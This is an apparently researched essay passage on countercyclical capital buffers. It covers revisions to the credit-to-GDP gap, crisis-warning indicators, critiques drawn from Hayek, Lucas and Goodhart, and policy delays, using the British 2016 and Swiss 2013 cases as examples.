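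Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, suspects that the credit-to-GDP gap looks good in American data partly because its designers had American crises in mind. Quast calculated gaps for 43 countries and followed each quarter's estimate through every later update. Many estimates never settled, although they should have done so within about three years if the unstable end point were the only problem. The estimate of the British gap for the end of 1995 started at about −4 points, rose to about 1 and then drifted back towards −4 over two decades. On average, later estimates had the opposite sign to the first one 37% of the time and implied a different buffer 39% of the time. The difference in buffers averaged 0.73% of risk-weighted assets. In Brazil, the real-time gap implied a buffer from 2008 until 2017 or 2018, but later estimates put credit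 well below its trend in those years.

Quast attributes the problem to the nearly straight trend. In most countries the ratio seems to behave like a random walk, meaning that its changes are unpredictable and permanent, so it has no fixed trend to return to. Standard tests could rule this out in only 4 of the 43 countries. Fitting a straight line to a random walk still produces apparent booms and slumps, which shift as new data tilt the line. In Quast's simulations, revisions grew to 88% of the typical gap when the series was a random walk, compared with 22% or less when it had a smooth trend.

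This finding means that defenders can no longer describe the gap as a departure from some normal level of credit. It also undermines Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism, which measures the first estimate of the gap against a later one that is no closer to the truth. If Quast is right, the only fair test of the gap is how well it has predicted crises.

Quast would replace the filter with the two-year change in the ratio, which needs no revision unless the data change. This would make it easier for officials to defend their past decisions. But a stable measure may still be a poor guide, and Quast did not choose this one for its ability to predict crises.

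Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo (2021), in *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps*, keep the filter but correct its estimates. In data from 26 countries, they too found revisions as large as the gap itself, but the errors lasted long enough to be predictable. The simplest version of their method adjusts today's gap by the amount that the estimate for six quarters ago has since been revised. If today's gap is 6 points and the earlier estimate has been revised down by 3 points, the corrected gap is 3 points and the suggested buffer falls from 1.25% to about 0.3%. The corrected gaps predicted crises more reliably than the originals and would have required more capital as crises began. Given Quast's doubts about the hindsight gap, the second result matters more because it does not depend on that gap being right.

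Even the value of 400,000 is disputed. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that a much lower value worked best for predicting banking crises. Lower values led to larger revisions in Edge and Meisenzahl's American data, so the gap that best predicts crises may also be heavily revised later.

### Recessions and the years after a boom

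The gap can rise without any new lending. If GDP falls by 4% in a recession, from £2 trillion to £1.92 trillion, £3 trillion of debt goes from 150% of GDP to about 156%. The trend barely moves, so the gap widens by about 6 points, and the guide implies that banks should hold more capital just when they should be drawing on it. The Basel Committee tells officials to disregard this kind of rise.

After a long boom the problem is the reverse, because the boom has pulled the trend up and the trend keeps rising for some time after credit has started to shrink. If the ratio climbs to 180% and then falls to 155% while the trend stands at 170%, the gap is −15 points. Credit then has to outgrow the trend by 17 points of GDP before the gap reaches the guide's threshold for a buffer, and a dangerous new boom could develop in the meantime. Quast's figures show a large negative US gap persisting for years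 after the 2008 crisis, although the two-year change returned to normal much sooner. Giese and colleagues recommend also watching the level of debt, since a heavily indebted economy is more vulnerable to shocks even when the ratio is below its trend.

In its January 2026 guidelines, the Basel Committee kept the credit-to-GDP gap as the common reference but warned that the gap's trend "does not capture turning points well".

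### What a warning is worth

An early-warning indicator can miss a crisis or raise a false alarm, and officials can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If they act on any gap above 2 points, they will catch more crises than if they wait for 10, but they will also restrict lending in more calm years.

Researchers often score an indicator by the area under a curve that plots the share of pre-crisis periods it flags against the share of calm periods it flags, at every possible threshold. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis period has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm one. If the readings before two crises were 4 and 9, and those in three calm periods were 1, 3 and 6, the pre-crisis reading would be higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the area would be 0.83. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

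An indicator with a good score can still produce mostly false alarms, because calm periods are so much more common. Suppose crises follow 10% of periods, and an indicator flags 80% of those periods and 25% of the calm ones. In 1,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 | 225 | 305 |
| No flag | 20 | 675 | 695 |

A crisis follows 80 out of 305 flags, or 26%, so almost three in four flags are false. But without a flag the chance of a crisis is only 3%, so the indicator does separate dangerous periods from safe ones.

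Whether officials should act on a 26% chance depends on what the buffer costs and how much damage it prevents. Suppose imposing it costs the economy £1 billion each time and prevents £8 billion of damage if a crisis follows. Acting on every flag costs £305 billion over the 1,000 periods and prevents £640 billion of damage. Acting in every period costs £1,000 billion and prevents only £800 billion. With these figures, officials are better off following the indicator, despite its false alarms.

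Officials should act on a flag if the damage prevented is more than 3.8 times the cost of the buffer (305 divided by 80), and ignore it otherwise. If the damage prevented is more than about 35 times the cost (695 divided by 20), they should require the buffer even without a flag, so they don't need the indicator.

People who agree about the error rate can therefore disagree about the policy. Edge and Meisenzahl's estimates help measure the cost, but they cover lost lending, which does not reduce output dollar for dollar. The buffer's benefit is only the damage that extra capital would prevent, which is less than the whole cost of a crisis. The calculation also treats all correct warnings as equally useful, but Drehmann and Yetman point out that a warning has to come early enough for officials to act, and not so early that support for the policy fades before the crisis arrives.

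### Can machine learning do better?

Drehmann and Yetman see more promise in combining several indicators than in finding a better filter. Greenwood and colleagues combined credit with asset prices, and machine learning can handle many more indicators. Drehmann and Yetman cite Alessi and Detken (2018), in which a random forest predicted crises better than a standard statistical model with the same variables, on data not used to build either model. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit has grown by more than a certain amount. It can pick up patterns that a researcher would have to build into a standard model, such as fast credit growth being dangerous mainly when house prices are also high.

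Suppose a better model still flagged 80% of pre-crisis periods but flagged only 15% of calm periods, down from 25%. The chance of a crisis after a flag would rise from 26% to 37%. This would be a useful gain, because the buffer would then need to prevent crisis losses of only 2.7 times its cost to break even, but most flags would still be false.

The main obstacle is the small number of crises. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) studies 33 countries from 1986 to 2015, a sample of 990 country-years with only 69 banking crises. If a model catches 80% of 69 crises, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%, even if the crises were independent. Many were not, since several countries had crises at the same time in 2008.

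Financial markets offer far more data, because prices change every day. *Systemic Risk Radar* (Neela, 2025) treats the market as a network and uses neural networks to look for changes in how its parts move together. Models with information about the network gave useful early warnings compared with models that lacked it. But the test covered only three episodes: the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic shock of 2020. Lending data could not have predicted the last of these. Daily prices also don't increase the number of crises available for testing, and a model that predicts market falls may be of little use in judging whether banks have lent too much.

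Machine learning may be more useful for recognising trouble that has already started. *Algorithmic Monitoring* (2026) uses it to measure market stress, which is more relevant to deciding when to release a buffer than when to build one. Officials deciding on a release don't have to recognise a crisis until it has begun. But the Basel Committee warns that even a sharp rise in the interest rates that risky borrowers pay can have other causes.

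## Dispersed knowledge and risks that react to the regulator

Better filters, more indicators and machine learning might help officials measure the credit cycle, but some critics think better measurement wouldn't be enough. Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek argue that much of what officials need to know never appears in statistics. Others argue that lenders react to both measured risk and the rules, so a pattern officials find in past data may disappear once they rely on it.

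### What lenders know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. Hayek thought they could not pass it to a central authority as statistics, because compiling statistics means adding together things that differ in important ways.

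Markets can use this knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears. The few people who know bid up the price, and tin users everywhere economise, though most never learn what happened.

Alexander William Salter, an economist at Texas Tech University, contends that economists who want regulators to reduce systemic risk ignore this knowledge problem, along with a separate problem of regulators' incentives. Applied to a mortgage boom, Hayek's reasoning has four premises:

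1. To tell a dangerous boom from a healthy one, officials must know how likely borrowers are to repay the new loans, as well as how much they have borrowed.
2. Lenders and borrowers on the spot are the best judges of this.
3. Most of what they know is lost when statisticians add the loans together.
4. Some of the knowledge emerges only through trading, because nobody knows what a loan is worth to everyone else until people bid for it.

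If all four are true, officials who overrule lenders replace a better informed judgement with a less informed one. Suppose mortgage lending grows by 10% in each of two towns. In one, local loan officers know that a new hospital is bringing in doctors and nurses. In the other, speculators are selling flats to each other. The national figure is 10%, and an authority that tightens in response restricts lending in both towns.

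The dispersed-knowledge argument is weaker against a capital buffer than against central planning, because banks still choose which loans to make. A bank that has to cut lending can use its local knowledge to turn away riskier borrowers, such as speculators, and keep lending to safer ones, such as nurses. But officials still have to set the size of the buffer using only aggregate data.

In a 2013 *Wall Street Journal* article, the economist John Cochrane doubts that anyone understands how bubbles form. He warns, "Fine-tuning a poorly understood system goes quickly awry." For example, he argues that standard economics predicts no link between low interest rates and bubbles, although many officials believe that low rates inflate them. He adds that investors have historically demanded more reward for taking risks in recessions, when interest rates were low. He also expects investors to start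 guessing which market the regulator will act against next, and this guessing could itself make prices unstable.

Cochrane would instead sharply limit short-term debt, which lenders can refuse to renew at the first sign of trouble. Regulators could impose this limit without having to diagnose a bubble. Malz, writing for the Cato Institute, likewise focuses on the structure of banking and argues that banks have too little capital.

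### Risk that builds while markets are calm

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) define endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that arise and grow within the system, and they describe how participants create this danger by reacting to each other. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. The engineers had assumed that thousands of people walking at random would not push the bridge sideways in step. But when the bridge moved a little, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed it further. Later tests found that the sway increased only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more joined them, so measurements from smaller crowds would have given little warning.

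Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk management to roulette, where a gambler can work out the odds from past spins because nobody's bet affects the wheel. Markets in a crisis are more like poker. Before the crash of October 1987, funds with about $100 billion, or 3% of the American stock market, were following formal programmes that required them to sell shares as prices fell. Prices dropped by about 10% in three days, which meant the funds had to sell $12 billion of shares. They had sold only $4 billion by the weekend, so they still had about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday.

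The same kind of reaction can build up risk in calm markets. Suppose a bank limits its loss on a bad day to £1 billion. If it expects bond prices to fall by 5% on a bad day, it can hold £20 billion of bonds. After a few quiet years, its risk model's estimate of that fall drops to 2.5%, so it buys another £20 billion. Then prices fall by 5%. The bank loses £2 billion, the estimate returns to 5%, and the bank has to sell £18 billion of its remaining £38 billion to get back within its limit. Other banks with similar models are selling too. This helps explain Crockett's observation that risk looks lowest near the peak, which Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, calls the paradox of instability.

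An official who knows this can treat calm as a warning. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, studied 60 countries with data from as early as 1800. They found that share-price volatility below its own trend predicted crises, especially when it lasted for five years. The level of volatility did not help to predict them, and high volatility mostly showed that a crisis had already begun. As a predictor, low volatility scored 0.76 on the scale from 0.5 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Participants' reactions can therefore produce a regular pattern as well as destroy one.

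### When the rule changes the pattern

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why a pattern that forecasts well may be a poor guide to policy. The economic models of his day had roughly this form:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ stands for people's habits, such as how much they spend out of an extra pound of income. Economists estimated θ from past data and held it fixed while they tested different policies in the model. Lucas objected that people form these habits with policy in mind, so a new policy changes θ. Suppose households have usually cut their spending by 90p for each pound of income they lost. If the government announces a one-year tax rise, they will probably cut spending by less, since they know their income will recover. A model that still uses 90p will overstate the fall in spending.

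The Lucas critique applies to the credit-to-GDP gap too. The gap's record of signalling past crises comes mostly from banks that did not expect a countercyclical buffer. Banks that do expect one may lend more cautiously in a boom, or take more risk because they count on relief in the slump. The old thresholds could then be too low or too high. Lucas thought economists had some chance of forecasting how people would respond to a rule that everyone had discussed and understood, but not to a series of unexplained decisions. His critique is therefore a stronger objection to improvised policy than to a published rule, and it does not establish how large the response will be.

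Goodhart's law is a looser version of the same idea. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of an account by the British economist Charles Goodhart, traces it to the early 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash might explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had picked. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives Goodhart's original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once officials use it for control. He meant it half as a joke, but he thought it covered a problem Lucas had left out, which is that officials with a target may overlook manipulation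 so that they can claim success.

In the mortgage market, for example, suppose crises have tended to follow when more than 15% of banks' new mortgages exceeded 90% of the property's value. The share reaches 20%, so the authority forbids banks to make such loans. Banks had been lending £20 billion a year in this way. Borrowers now go without £6 billion of that and get the other £14 billion from non-banks, lenders that take no deposits and aren't covered by the ban.

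| New mortgages in a year | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, all loans | £100 billion | £80 billion |
| Banks, loans above 90% | £20 billion | none |
| Non-banks, all loans | £10 billion | £24 billion |
| Non-banks, loans above 90% | £5 billion | £19 billion |
| Share of bank lending above 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of all lending above 90% | 23% | 18% |

The official indicator has dropped from well above the danger level to zero, while risky lending has fallen by only about a quarter, from £25 billion to £19 billion. Banks may still be exposed to the risk. If the non-banks borrow 90% of their money from banks, £12.6 billion of the £14 billion returns to the banks' books as loans to financial firms. The credit-to-GDP gap would be less misleading, because it counts loans from every lender, and total lending has fallen only from £110 billion to £104 billion. But it would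 not show that more of the lending now depends on money that non-banks have to keep borrowing.

Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2010), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, describe what happened to such funding in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, an investor could buy $1 billion of highly rated securities backed by car loans with $20 million of its own money and borrow the rest overnight. At the height of the crisis, lenders wanted the investor to put up $500 million. Investors without the cash had to sell. Hanson and his co-authors warn that stricter rules for banks will partly fail if they drive lending elsewhere. They want similar requirements for whoever holds a given loan, but concede that this is not easy to arrange.

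The evidence suggests that such reactions occur but does not show that they usually cancel the policy's effects. The commentary on the Cato Institute's website cites research by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek as finding considerable leakage around macroprudential rules. Borrowers and lenders can also adjust without leaving the banks. Cesnak, Cupak and colleagues found that tighter borrower limits in Slovakia reduced the riskiest mortgages but pushed safer ones up towards the limits, so the overall risk of the banks' mortgages increased.

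### Why officials left the rules open

After the financial crisis, policymakers created tools that were meant to vary with the cycle, but never settled when supervisors should use them. Stellinga (2019), in *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy*, argues that endogenous risk created problems policymakers could not eliminate through design. The paper draws on policy documents and 2016 interviews with regulators and bankers. Other scholars blame bank lobbying, inertia or disagreements between countries.

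The first difficulty was measuring risk. Indicators based on market prices are reassuring when investors are too optimistic, and indicators based on past crises can miss new kinds of risk. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, planned to publish a colour-coded map of these risks but decided to keep it for internal use. An EU policymaker told Stellinga that many of the indicators "started to signal green exactly when we were most preoccupied".

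Policymakers also feared how banks and investors would react to their decisions. If they tied the buffer to one indicator, banks would adapt until the indicator was no longer informative. If they left the decision to supervisors, investors might take a sudden increase in the buffer as a sign that the authorities knew of an imminent danger, and a release as an official declaration of a crisis. Even making banks use a more cautious risk model could backfire if it led them all to sell at once. So policymakers left the decision to supervisors and gave them a long list of indicators. In 2016 Britain's Financial Policy Committee had 18 core indicators and did not specify how they would determine the buffer.

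Interviews are good evidence of what officials worried about but weaker evidence that these worries shaped the rules, because officials who wanted discretion for other reasons could have given the same explanation. Stellinga's argument makes a precise, permanent rule look unrealistic, but a rough rule that officials revise occasionally could still do some good.

### How well the replies work

Defenders of macroprudential policy challenge Hayek's premise that people on the spot are the best judges. Cochrane quotes Ben Bernanke's example of a firm that relies heavily on short-term borrowing. Whether this endangers the system depends on how many similar firms do the same, whether they borrow from the same few lenders, and whether they would all have to sell at once. No single firm can find this out, but an authority can demand figures from all of them.

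Hayek recognised that people need to know something about the rest of the economy, and he thought they could learn enough from prices. That works for tin, because a tin user doesn't need to know why tin has become scarce. But a lender needs to know why credit is cheap, since a low interest rate on a mortgage bond may mean that the borrowers are sound or that investors with too much debt have all crowded into the same bond.

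This reply rebuts the claim that officials always know less than the market, but it does not show that they know enough to fine-tune the market. Cochrane doubts that anyone alive will see precise answers to Bernanke's questions, and supervisors before 2008 missed dangers visible in the available data. Officials also lack information from non-banks that do not report to them.

Hanson and his co-authors dispute the argument's assumption that lenders will put what they know to good use. Suppose Bank A saves £20 million a year by using short-term debt. Each year there is a one in 50 chance of a crisis that would force it to sell bonds quickly and give up profitable business worth £800 million. Its expected loss is £16 million a year, so it takes the debt. But its sales would also lower the price of bonds that other banks use as collateral, forcing them to refuse sound borrowers at a cost to the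 economy of another £600 million, or £12 million a year on average. The debt's total expected cost is therefore £28 million a year, more than it saves, but Bank A has no reason to count the £12 million that falls on others and would make the same choice even if it knew everything.

The Cato commentary calls this reasoning absurd because it would justify a central planner for every industry, since any firm that produces too much lowers the price its rivals receive. Normally the rivals' loss is their customers' gain, and the economy wastes nothing. The published version of Hanson, Kashyap and Stein's paper (2011) explains why banking can be different. When banks can borrow only as much as their collateral is worth, a fall in the collateral's price reduces how much they can lend. The Cato objection therefore fails wherever that borrowing limit matters. The harm to others justifies some restraint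 on Bank A, but officials still need to know how much restraint to impose and when to change it, and Hayek's followers say they lack that knowledge.

Defenders can also accept that officials are poorly informed but argue that the policy is still useful. In the mortgage example, the cap worked much less well than the indicator suggested, but it still removed £6 billion of risky loans a year. Peydró, Rodriguez-Tous and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional consequences of borrower-based macroprudential tools*, reviewed research from a range of countries and concluded that most studies found borrower limits effective, with fewer defaults and steadier house prices in bad times. Carro, Galán and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a literature review for the Bank of Spain. The Slovak result is a reason to check where the loans go, but it does not outweigh these reviews. Stellinga also thinks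 that limits on mortgages and on banks' total borrowing can make the system more stable.

This reply is the most successful of the three, but it works best for limits that stay in place throughout the cycle. The evidence on adjusting policy as risks build up is less encouraging. In *Would Macroprudential Regulation Have Prevented the Last Crisis?*, Aikman, Bridges and colleagues (2019) thought a body like Britain's Financial Policy Committee would have a better chance than its American counterpart in a repeat of 2008, because it has many of the necessary powers. They still expected it to struggle to spot the risks early enough.

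Alex Brazier, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability strategy, argued that regulators should stop trying to predict downturns and ask how bad one could be. The Cato commentary calls this confusing, because someone has to judge where the cycle is if the buffer is supposed to move with it. Brazier's question is enough for setting a fixed level of capital. But officials who want to raise the buffer in a boom need some evidence that the danger has grown, and they need it at least a year before the losses arrive.

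## Acting in time: delays between a signal and its effect

Even officials who read the credit cycle correctly cannot change banks' behaviour immediately. If a measure meant to restrain a boom takes too long to work, it may affect banks and borrowers in the slump that follows. The damage depends on how long the delay and the cycle last, and on what officials are trying to achieve.

### Where the time goes

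Officials start with old data. When the BIS published its *Early warning indicators* on 6 March 2016, most of the figures were for the third quarter of 2015, which had ended more than five months earlier.

Policymakers also need time to decide. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, note that policymakers usually watch a trend for a while before acting on it. This can take years in a difficult case. Donald Kohn, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, described such a case in a 2008 speech at the Cato Institute, *Monetary Policy and Asset Prices Revisited*. By the start of 2004, one set of the Federal Reserve's models indicated that American houses were significantly overvalued. As late as December 2005, the year before the market peaked, another set suggested that prices could be justified.

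The formal decision adds less delay. British law requires the Financial Policy Committee to set the buffer rate every quarter, so officials who have made up their minds wait three months at most. In Switzerland the central bank proposes a change and the government decides. Political reluctance can make this stage much longer.

Banks then get notice before the increase takes effect. In 2016 Britain gave the full 12 months that the Basel Committee allows, while Switzerland gave seven and a half months in 2013 and five in 2014. The Bank of Spain moved more slowly when it chose a 1% buffer in 2024. According to Funcas (2024), banks had to hold half of it by October 2025 and the rest by October 2026.

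The effect on lending is the hardest part to measure. Drehmann and Juselius found hardly any research on how long macroprudential measures take to work. Interest rates typically take one to two years to affect inflation, and they expected macroprudential policy to take at least as long. But banks can start adjusting on the day of the announcement, so some of this delay overlaps with the notice period.

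Borrower limits can take effect sooner, because a bank doesn't have to raise capital before it refuses a large mortgage. Swiss banks' revised self-regulatory rules for mortgage lending took effect in July 2012, a month after they were announced. But such rules usually apply only to new loans. If new mortgages replace a tenth of the outstanding debt each year, more than 70% of the debt will still predate the rules after three years.

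| Part of the delay | Raising the buffer | Introducing a borrower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 5 months | about 5 months |
| Recognition | up to about 2 years in the American housing boom | similar |
| Decision | up to 3 months in Britain | no fixed timetable |
| Notice | 5 to 12 months, or 2 years for Spain's full increase | about 1 month for the Swiss mortgage rules |
| Effect on lending | uncertain, perhaps 1 to 2 years | immediate for new loans, years for total debt |

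If officials recognise the danger as soon as the data arrive and give five months' notice, banks must have the extra capital within a year of the events the data describe. If officials argue for two years, wait three months for a meeting and give a full year's notice, the total delay is more than three and a half years. A borrower limit that is already in place avoids most of these delays.

### How late is too late?

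Milton Friedman, an American economist who favoured fixed rules for policy, worked out in 1953 how well timed a policy must be to do any good. His essay, *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, concerned government efforts to keep employment high, but the mathematics applies equally well to lending. Forder and Monnery (2019), in *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, consider the essay his most important contribution to the subject, although they say he later played down the formal argument in favour of a looser one based on evidence.

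Let X be how far lending would be from its normal level without any policy, and let Y be the amount that policy adds to lending or takes away. Actual lending then differs from normal by X + Y. Its variance, a standard measure of the size of fluctuations, is:

variance of (X + Y) = σX² + σY² + 2rσXσY

Here σX and σY are the standard deviations of X and Y, or roughly their typical sizes. The correlation between them, r, is −1 if policy always pushes exactly against the cycle and +1 if it always pushes with it. Policy makes lending more stable only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which requires:

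r < −½ × σY / σX

A policy whose effects vary as much as the cycle therefore needs a correlation with it below −0.5 to stabilize lending. A policy uncorrelated with the cycle always makes lending less stable, because it adds its own fluctuations. The best size for the policy is σY = −r × σX, which removes a fraction r² of the original variance.

In *Characterising the financial cycle*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2012) studied credit and property prices in seven advanced economies from 1960 to 2011 and found that financial cycles lasted about 16 years on average. Suppose lending rises and falls in a smooth 16-year wave, and officials try to offset it with an opposite wave that arrives d years late. The correlation between the two waves is then −cos(360° × d / 16).

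| Delay | Correlation | Variance removed by the best-sized policy | Effect on variance of a policy as large as the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.92 | 85% | falls by 85% |
| 2 years | −0.71 | 50% | falls by 41% |
| 3 years | −0.38 | 15% | rises by 23% |
| 4 years | 0 | none | doubles |
| 5 years | +0.38 | none | nearly triples |

With a 16-year lending cycle and a three-year delay, officials do best when policy's effect on lending is about 38% as large as the cycle's swings. A typical swing of £100 billion then shrinks only to about £92 billion. If the effect is more than about 77% as large, policy makes the swings larger. With a delay of four years, a quarter of the cycle, no policy of any size reduces the swings.

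### What a regular cycle leaves out

The result depends heavily on the length of the cycle. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that cycles which peaked after 1998 lasted nearly 20 years on average, compared with 11 for earlier ones. The best policy with a three-year delay would remove about 35% of the variance in a 20-year cycle, but any policy with that delay would do harm in an 11-year cycle. Cycle length also varies by type of debt. In *Short and medium term financial-real cycles* (2018), Stockhammer, Calvert Jump and colleagues found cycles of 8 to 11 years in business debt and 14 to 26 years in household debt. A three-year delay would therefore be too long for a policy aimed at business debt, but a policy aimed at mortgages might still do some good.

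If the cycle were regular, though, officials could eliminate the problem by acting three years ahead. They could even do so without tracking dates, by reacting to credit's growth rather than its level. In a smooth wave, credit grows fastest a quarter of a cycle before it peaks, so this would gain them four years. But in *Measuring financial cycle time*, Filardo, Lombardi and Raczko examined 120 years of data and found that booms and busts recur without following an obvious timetable. Officials who act ahead of an irregular cycle may find that the boom ends early or runs for another decade.

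The calculation also assumes that officials measure the cycle perfectly and know how strongly their policy affects lending. Mistakes about either would weaken the correlation or leave the policy at the wrong size. But the calculation applies the same delay to tightening and loosening, although officials can release a buffer at once. Variance is also an imperfect measure of what the public cares about. A policy that prevents one banking crisis but leaves ordinary ups and downs untouched would be well worth having, even though it would do badly on Friedman's test.

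### When the signal itself is late

Danielsson and colleagues argue that policy can become procyclical, amplifying the booms and busts it is supposed to dampen, when officials respond late to indicators that already lag. One such indicator is the European Central Bank's index of financial stress, which relies on market prices. It averaged 11% from 1999 until 2006, then 54% in 2008 and 2009. An authority that tightened when this index rose would have restricted credit during the crisis.

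Their example of bad timing is Japan in 2007, when the authorities issued guidance restricting bank lending to property developers while foreign lenders were leaving the same market. A severe credit crunch followed. The case illustrates the danger well, but it does not show how much of the crunch the guidance caused.

This argument is much stronger against measures of market stress than against measures of credit. Drehmann and Juselius tested several indicators on 27 economies and 25 crises since the early 1980s. They wanted a warning at least a year and a half to two years before a crisis, to leave time for action. The credit-to-GDP gap performed consistently well even five years ahead. The main alternative was the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and required repayments. It was extremely accurate in the last year before a crisis but less so at longer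 horizons. The published version of the study, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), ranks the two the same way. So the clearest warning tends to come too late for a bank with a year's notice to build the buffer.

Danielsson and colleagues also expect banks to exploit a predictable delay. A bank that foresees tighter credit rules in a few quarters has a reason to lend as much as it can before they take effect, and to be less careful about whom it lends to. This is a serious problem for a cap on new mortgages, which doesn't cover loans made before it starts, but less so for a capital buffer, which applies to existing loans too. A bank that adds £10 billion of risk-weighted loans before a 1% buffer takes effect will need another £100 million of capital when it does.

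Even prompt action could backfire, in their view, because a smoother credit cycle may encourage people to take more risk. Officials may also be too slow to loosen policy. After the 2008 crisis, they raised capital standards when a countercyclical policy would have relaxed them.

Kohn reached a similar conclusion about timing from inside the Federal Reserve. The crisis had made him "a little less dubious" that officials could identify a serious bubble before it burst, but he still doubted that they could do so early enough. The evidence becomes more convincing as a bubble grows, but by then the bubble may be close to collapsing on its own. Tighter policy would then hit the economy together with the crash. He estimated that higher interest rates would have helped only if officials had raised them at least a year before the 2006 peak in American property, and probably earlier.

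Acting much earlier would have had its own drawback. Kohn pointed out that in mid-2003 unemployment was still rising and inflation seemed likely to fall too low. The American credit-to-GDP gap was also at a warning level in the second quarter of 2003, so the same objection would have applied to a buffer based on it.

Kohn was discussing interest rates, and he did not think the delay ruled out other tools. He told the same audience that regulatory changes would probably be the most effective way to make another severe crisis less likely. In a speech the following year, he expressed "a strong preference for using prudential regulation" to deal with problems in credit and asset markets (Kohn, 2009). But his argument about timing also applies to regulation that officials tighten only after they detect a bubble.

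### Britain withdraws an increase

In March 2016, Britain's Financial Policy Committee raised the countercyclical buffer from zero to 0.5% and said it expected to raise it to 1% if risks stayed the same. It judged that domestic credit risks were no longer subdued and that global risks had grown. The committee gave banks until 29 March 2017 to comply, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee statement from its policy meeting, 23 March 2016* (2016).

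Three months later, on 23 June, Britain voted to leave the European Union. By 1 July the pound had fallen by 9% and the shares of British banks by 20% on average. The committee cut the buffer back to zero that day, nine months before the increase was due to take effect, and said it expected to keep it there until at least June 2017.

Cancelling a future requirement would not normally release capital. But as the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2016) explains, supervisors already required many banks to hold capital against some of the same risks. Supervisors had planned to remove the overlap when the new buffer took effect, and the committee asked them to remove it immediately. This lowered capital requirements by £5.7 billion. The committee estimated that banks could then lend up to £150 billion more, which assumes that each pound of capital supports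 about £26 of lending. Banks that accounted for 90% of lending to the British economy benefited at once, while the others avoided an increase in requirements over the next nine months.

Officials can loosen much faster than they can tighten. In this episode they loosened eight days after the vote, whereas the increase had come with a year's notice. In March, the committee had named the referendum as the most significant near-term domestic risk to financial stability, but an increase announced then could not take full effect before the vote. The committee would have had almost nothing to release if supervisors had not already required the overlapping capital.

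The slump the committee feared did not arrive. In October 2016 the Bank of England reported that several economic indicators had recovered from their lows after the referendum. By March 2018 the committee had set the buffer at 1% and was considering going higher, according to Business Recorder's *Bank of England considered bank capital buffer hike*. It had first judged 1% appropriate two years earlier. With hindsight, the cut was probably unnecessary and delayed the buffer, but officials could not have known that in the week after the vote. Keeping the increase would have risked a fall in bank lending.

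### Switzerland moves early

Swiss officials had a slower-moving problem, a long boom in house prices and mortgages. In the second half of 2012 the Swiss National Bank decided against proposing a buffer. It saw some signs that the boom might be slowing, RTTNews reported, and stricter mortgage rules were already on the way. The bank later proposed one after all, and on 13 February 2013 the government acted on the proposal and introduced a 1% buffer on home loans.

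The financial supervisor, FINMA, had advised against it. FINMA (2013) agreed that parts of the property market showed signs of overheating, but wanted to see first whether the mortgage rules of July 2012 and the capital rules of January 2013 would slow lending. It described the decision as an "early activation". Banks had until 30 September to comply. Swissinfo's *Mortgage lending restriction irritates banks* put the extra capital at around 3 billion Swiss francs.

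Less than a year later, the government doubled the buffer to 2%, effective 30 June 2014. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council reinforces measures to counter overheating on mortgage market* (2014), mortgage debt had reached worrying levels relative to income. House prices had not been so high relative to rents since the boom of the late 1980s. The measures so far had made banks more resilient, but the imbalances had grown.

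FINMA's advice was reasonable, since a second restriction may be unnecessary if the first is about to work. But officials who wait for each measure to show results before taking the next add one delay to another. If the Swiss had waited until January 2014 to act and given the same notice, banks would have had to meet the first 1% about a year later than they did.

The case gives little support to the idea that a buffer can stop a boom. Mortgages and house prices kept rising strongly, although they might have risen faster without the buffer. The government said its main aim was to make banks and the economy more resilient, with slower lending as a second benefit. By that standard, acting before the evidence was complete looks like a good decision.

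### Having capital ready

Friedman's test is demanding because a policy is judged by its effect on lending at each moment. Officials who only want to have capital ready for a crash can require it early, so the warning only has to precede the crash by more than the total delay. A signal five years before the crash would leave them over a year to spare even in the slow case, with two years of argument and a full year's notice.

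Acting early does less harm if the buffer has little effect on lending. ECB (2022) expects large benefits from stronger banks and from releasing buffers in downturns. It says the effect on credit supply depends on the state of the economy and on how much a lack of capital constrains banks. In a boom, profits are usually high and banks can keep some of them to meet the requirement. Banque de France's *Activation of countercyclical capital buffers in Europe* (2023) reports no negative effects in countries that had activated the buffer. Edge and Meisenzahl's much larger estimates of lost lending came from American false alarms in 2001 and 2003, when the economy was weak.

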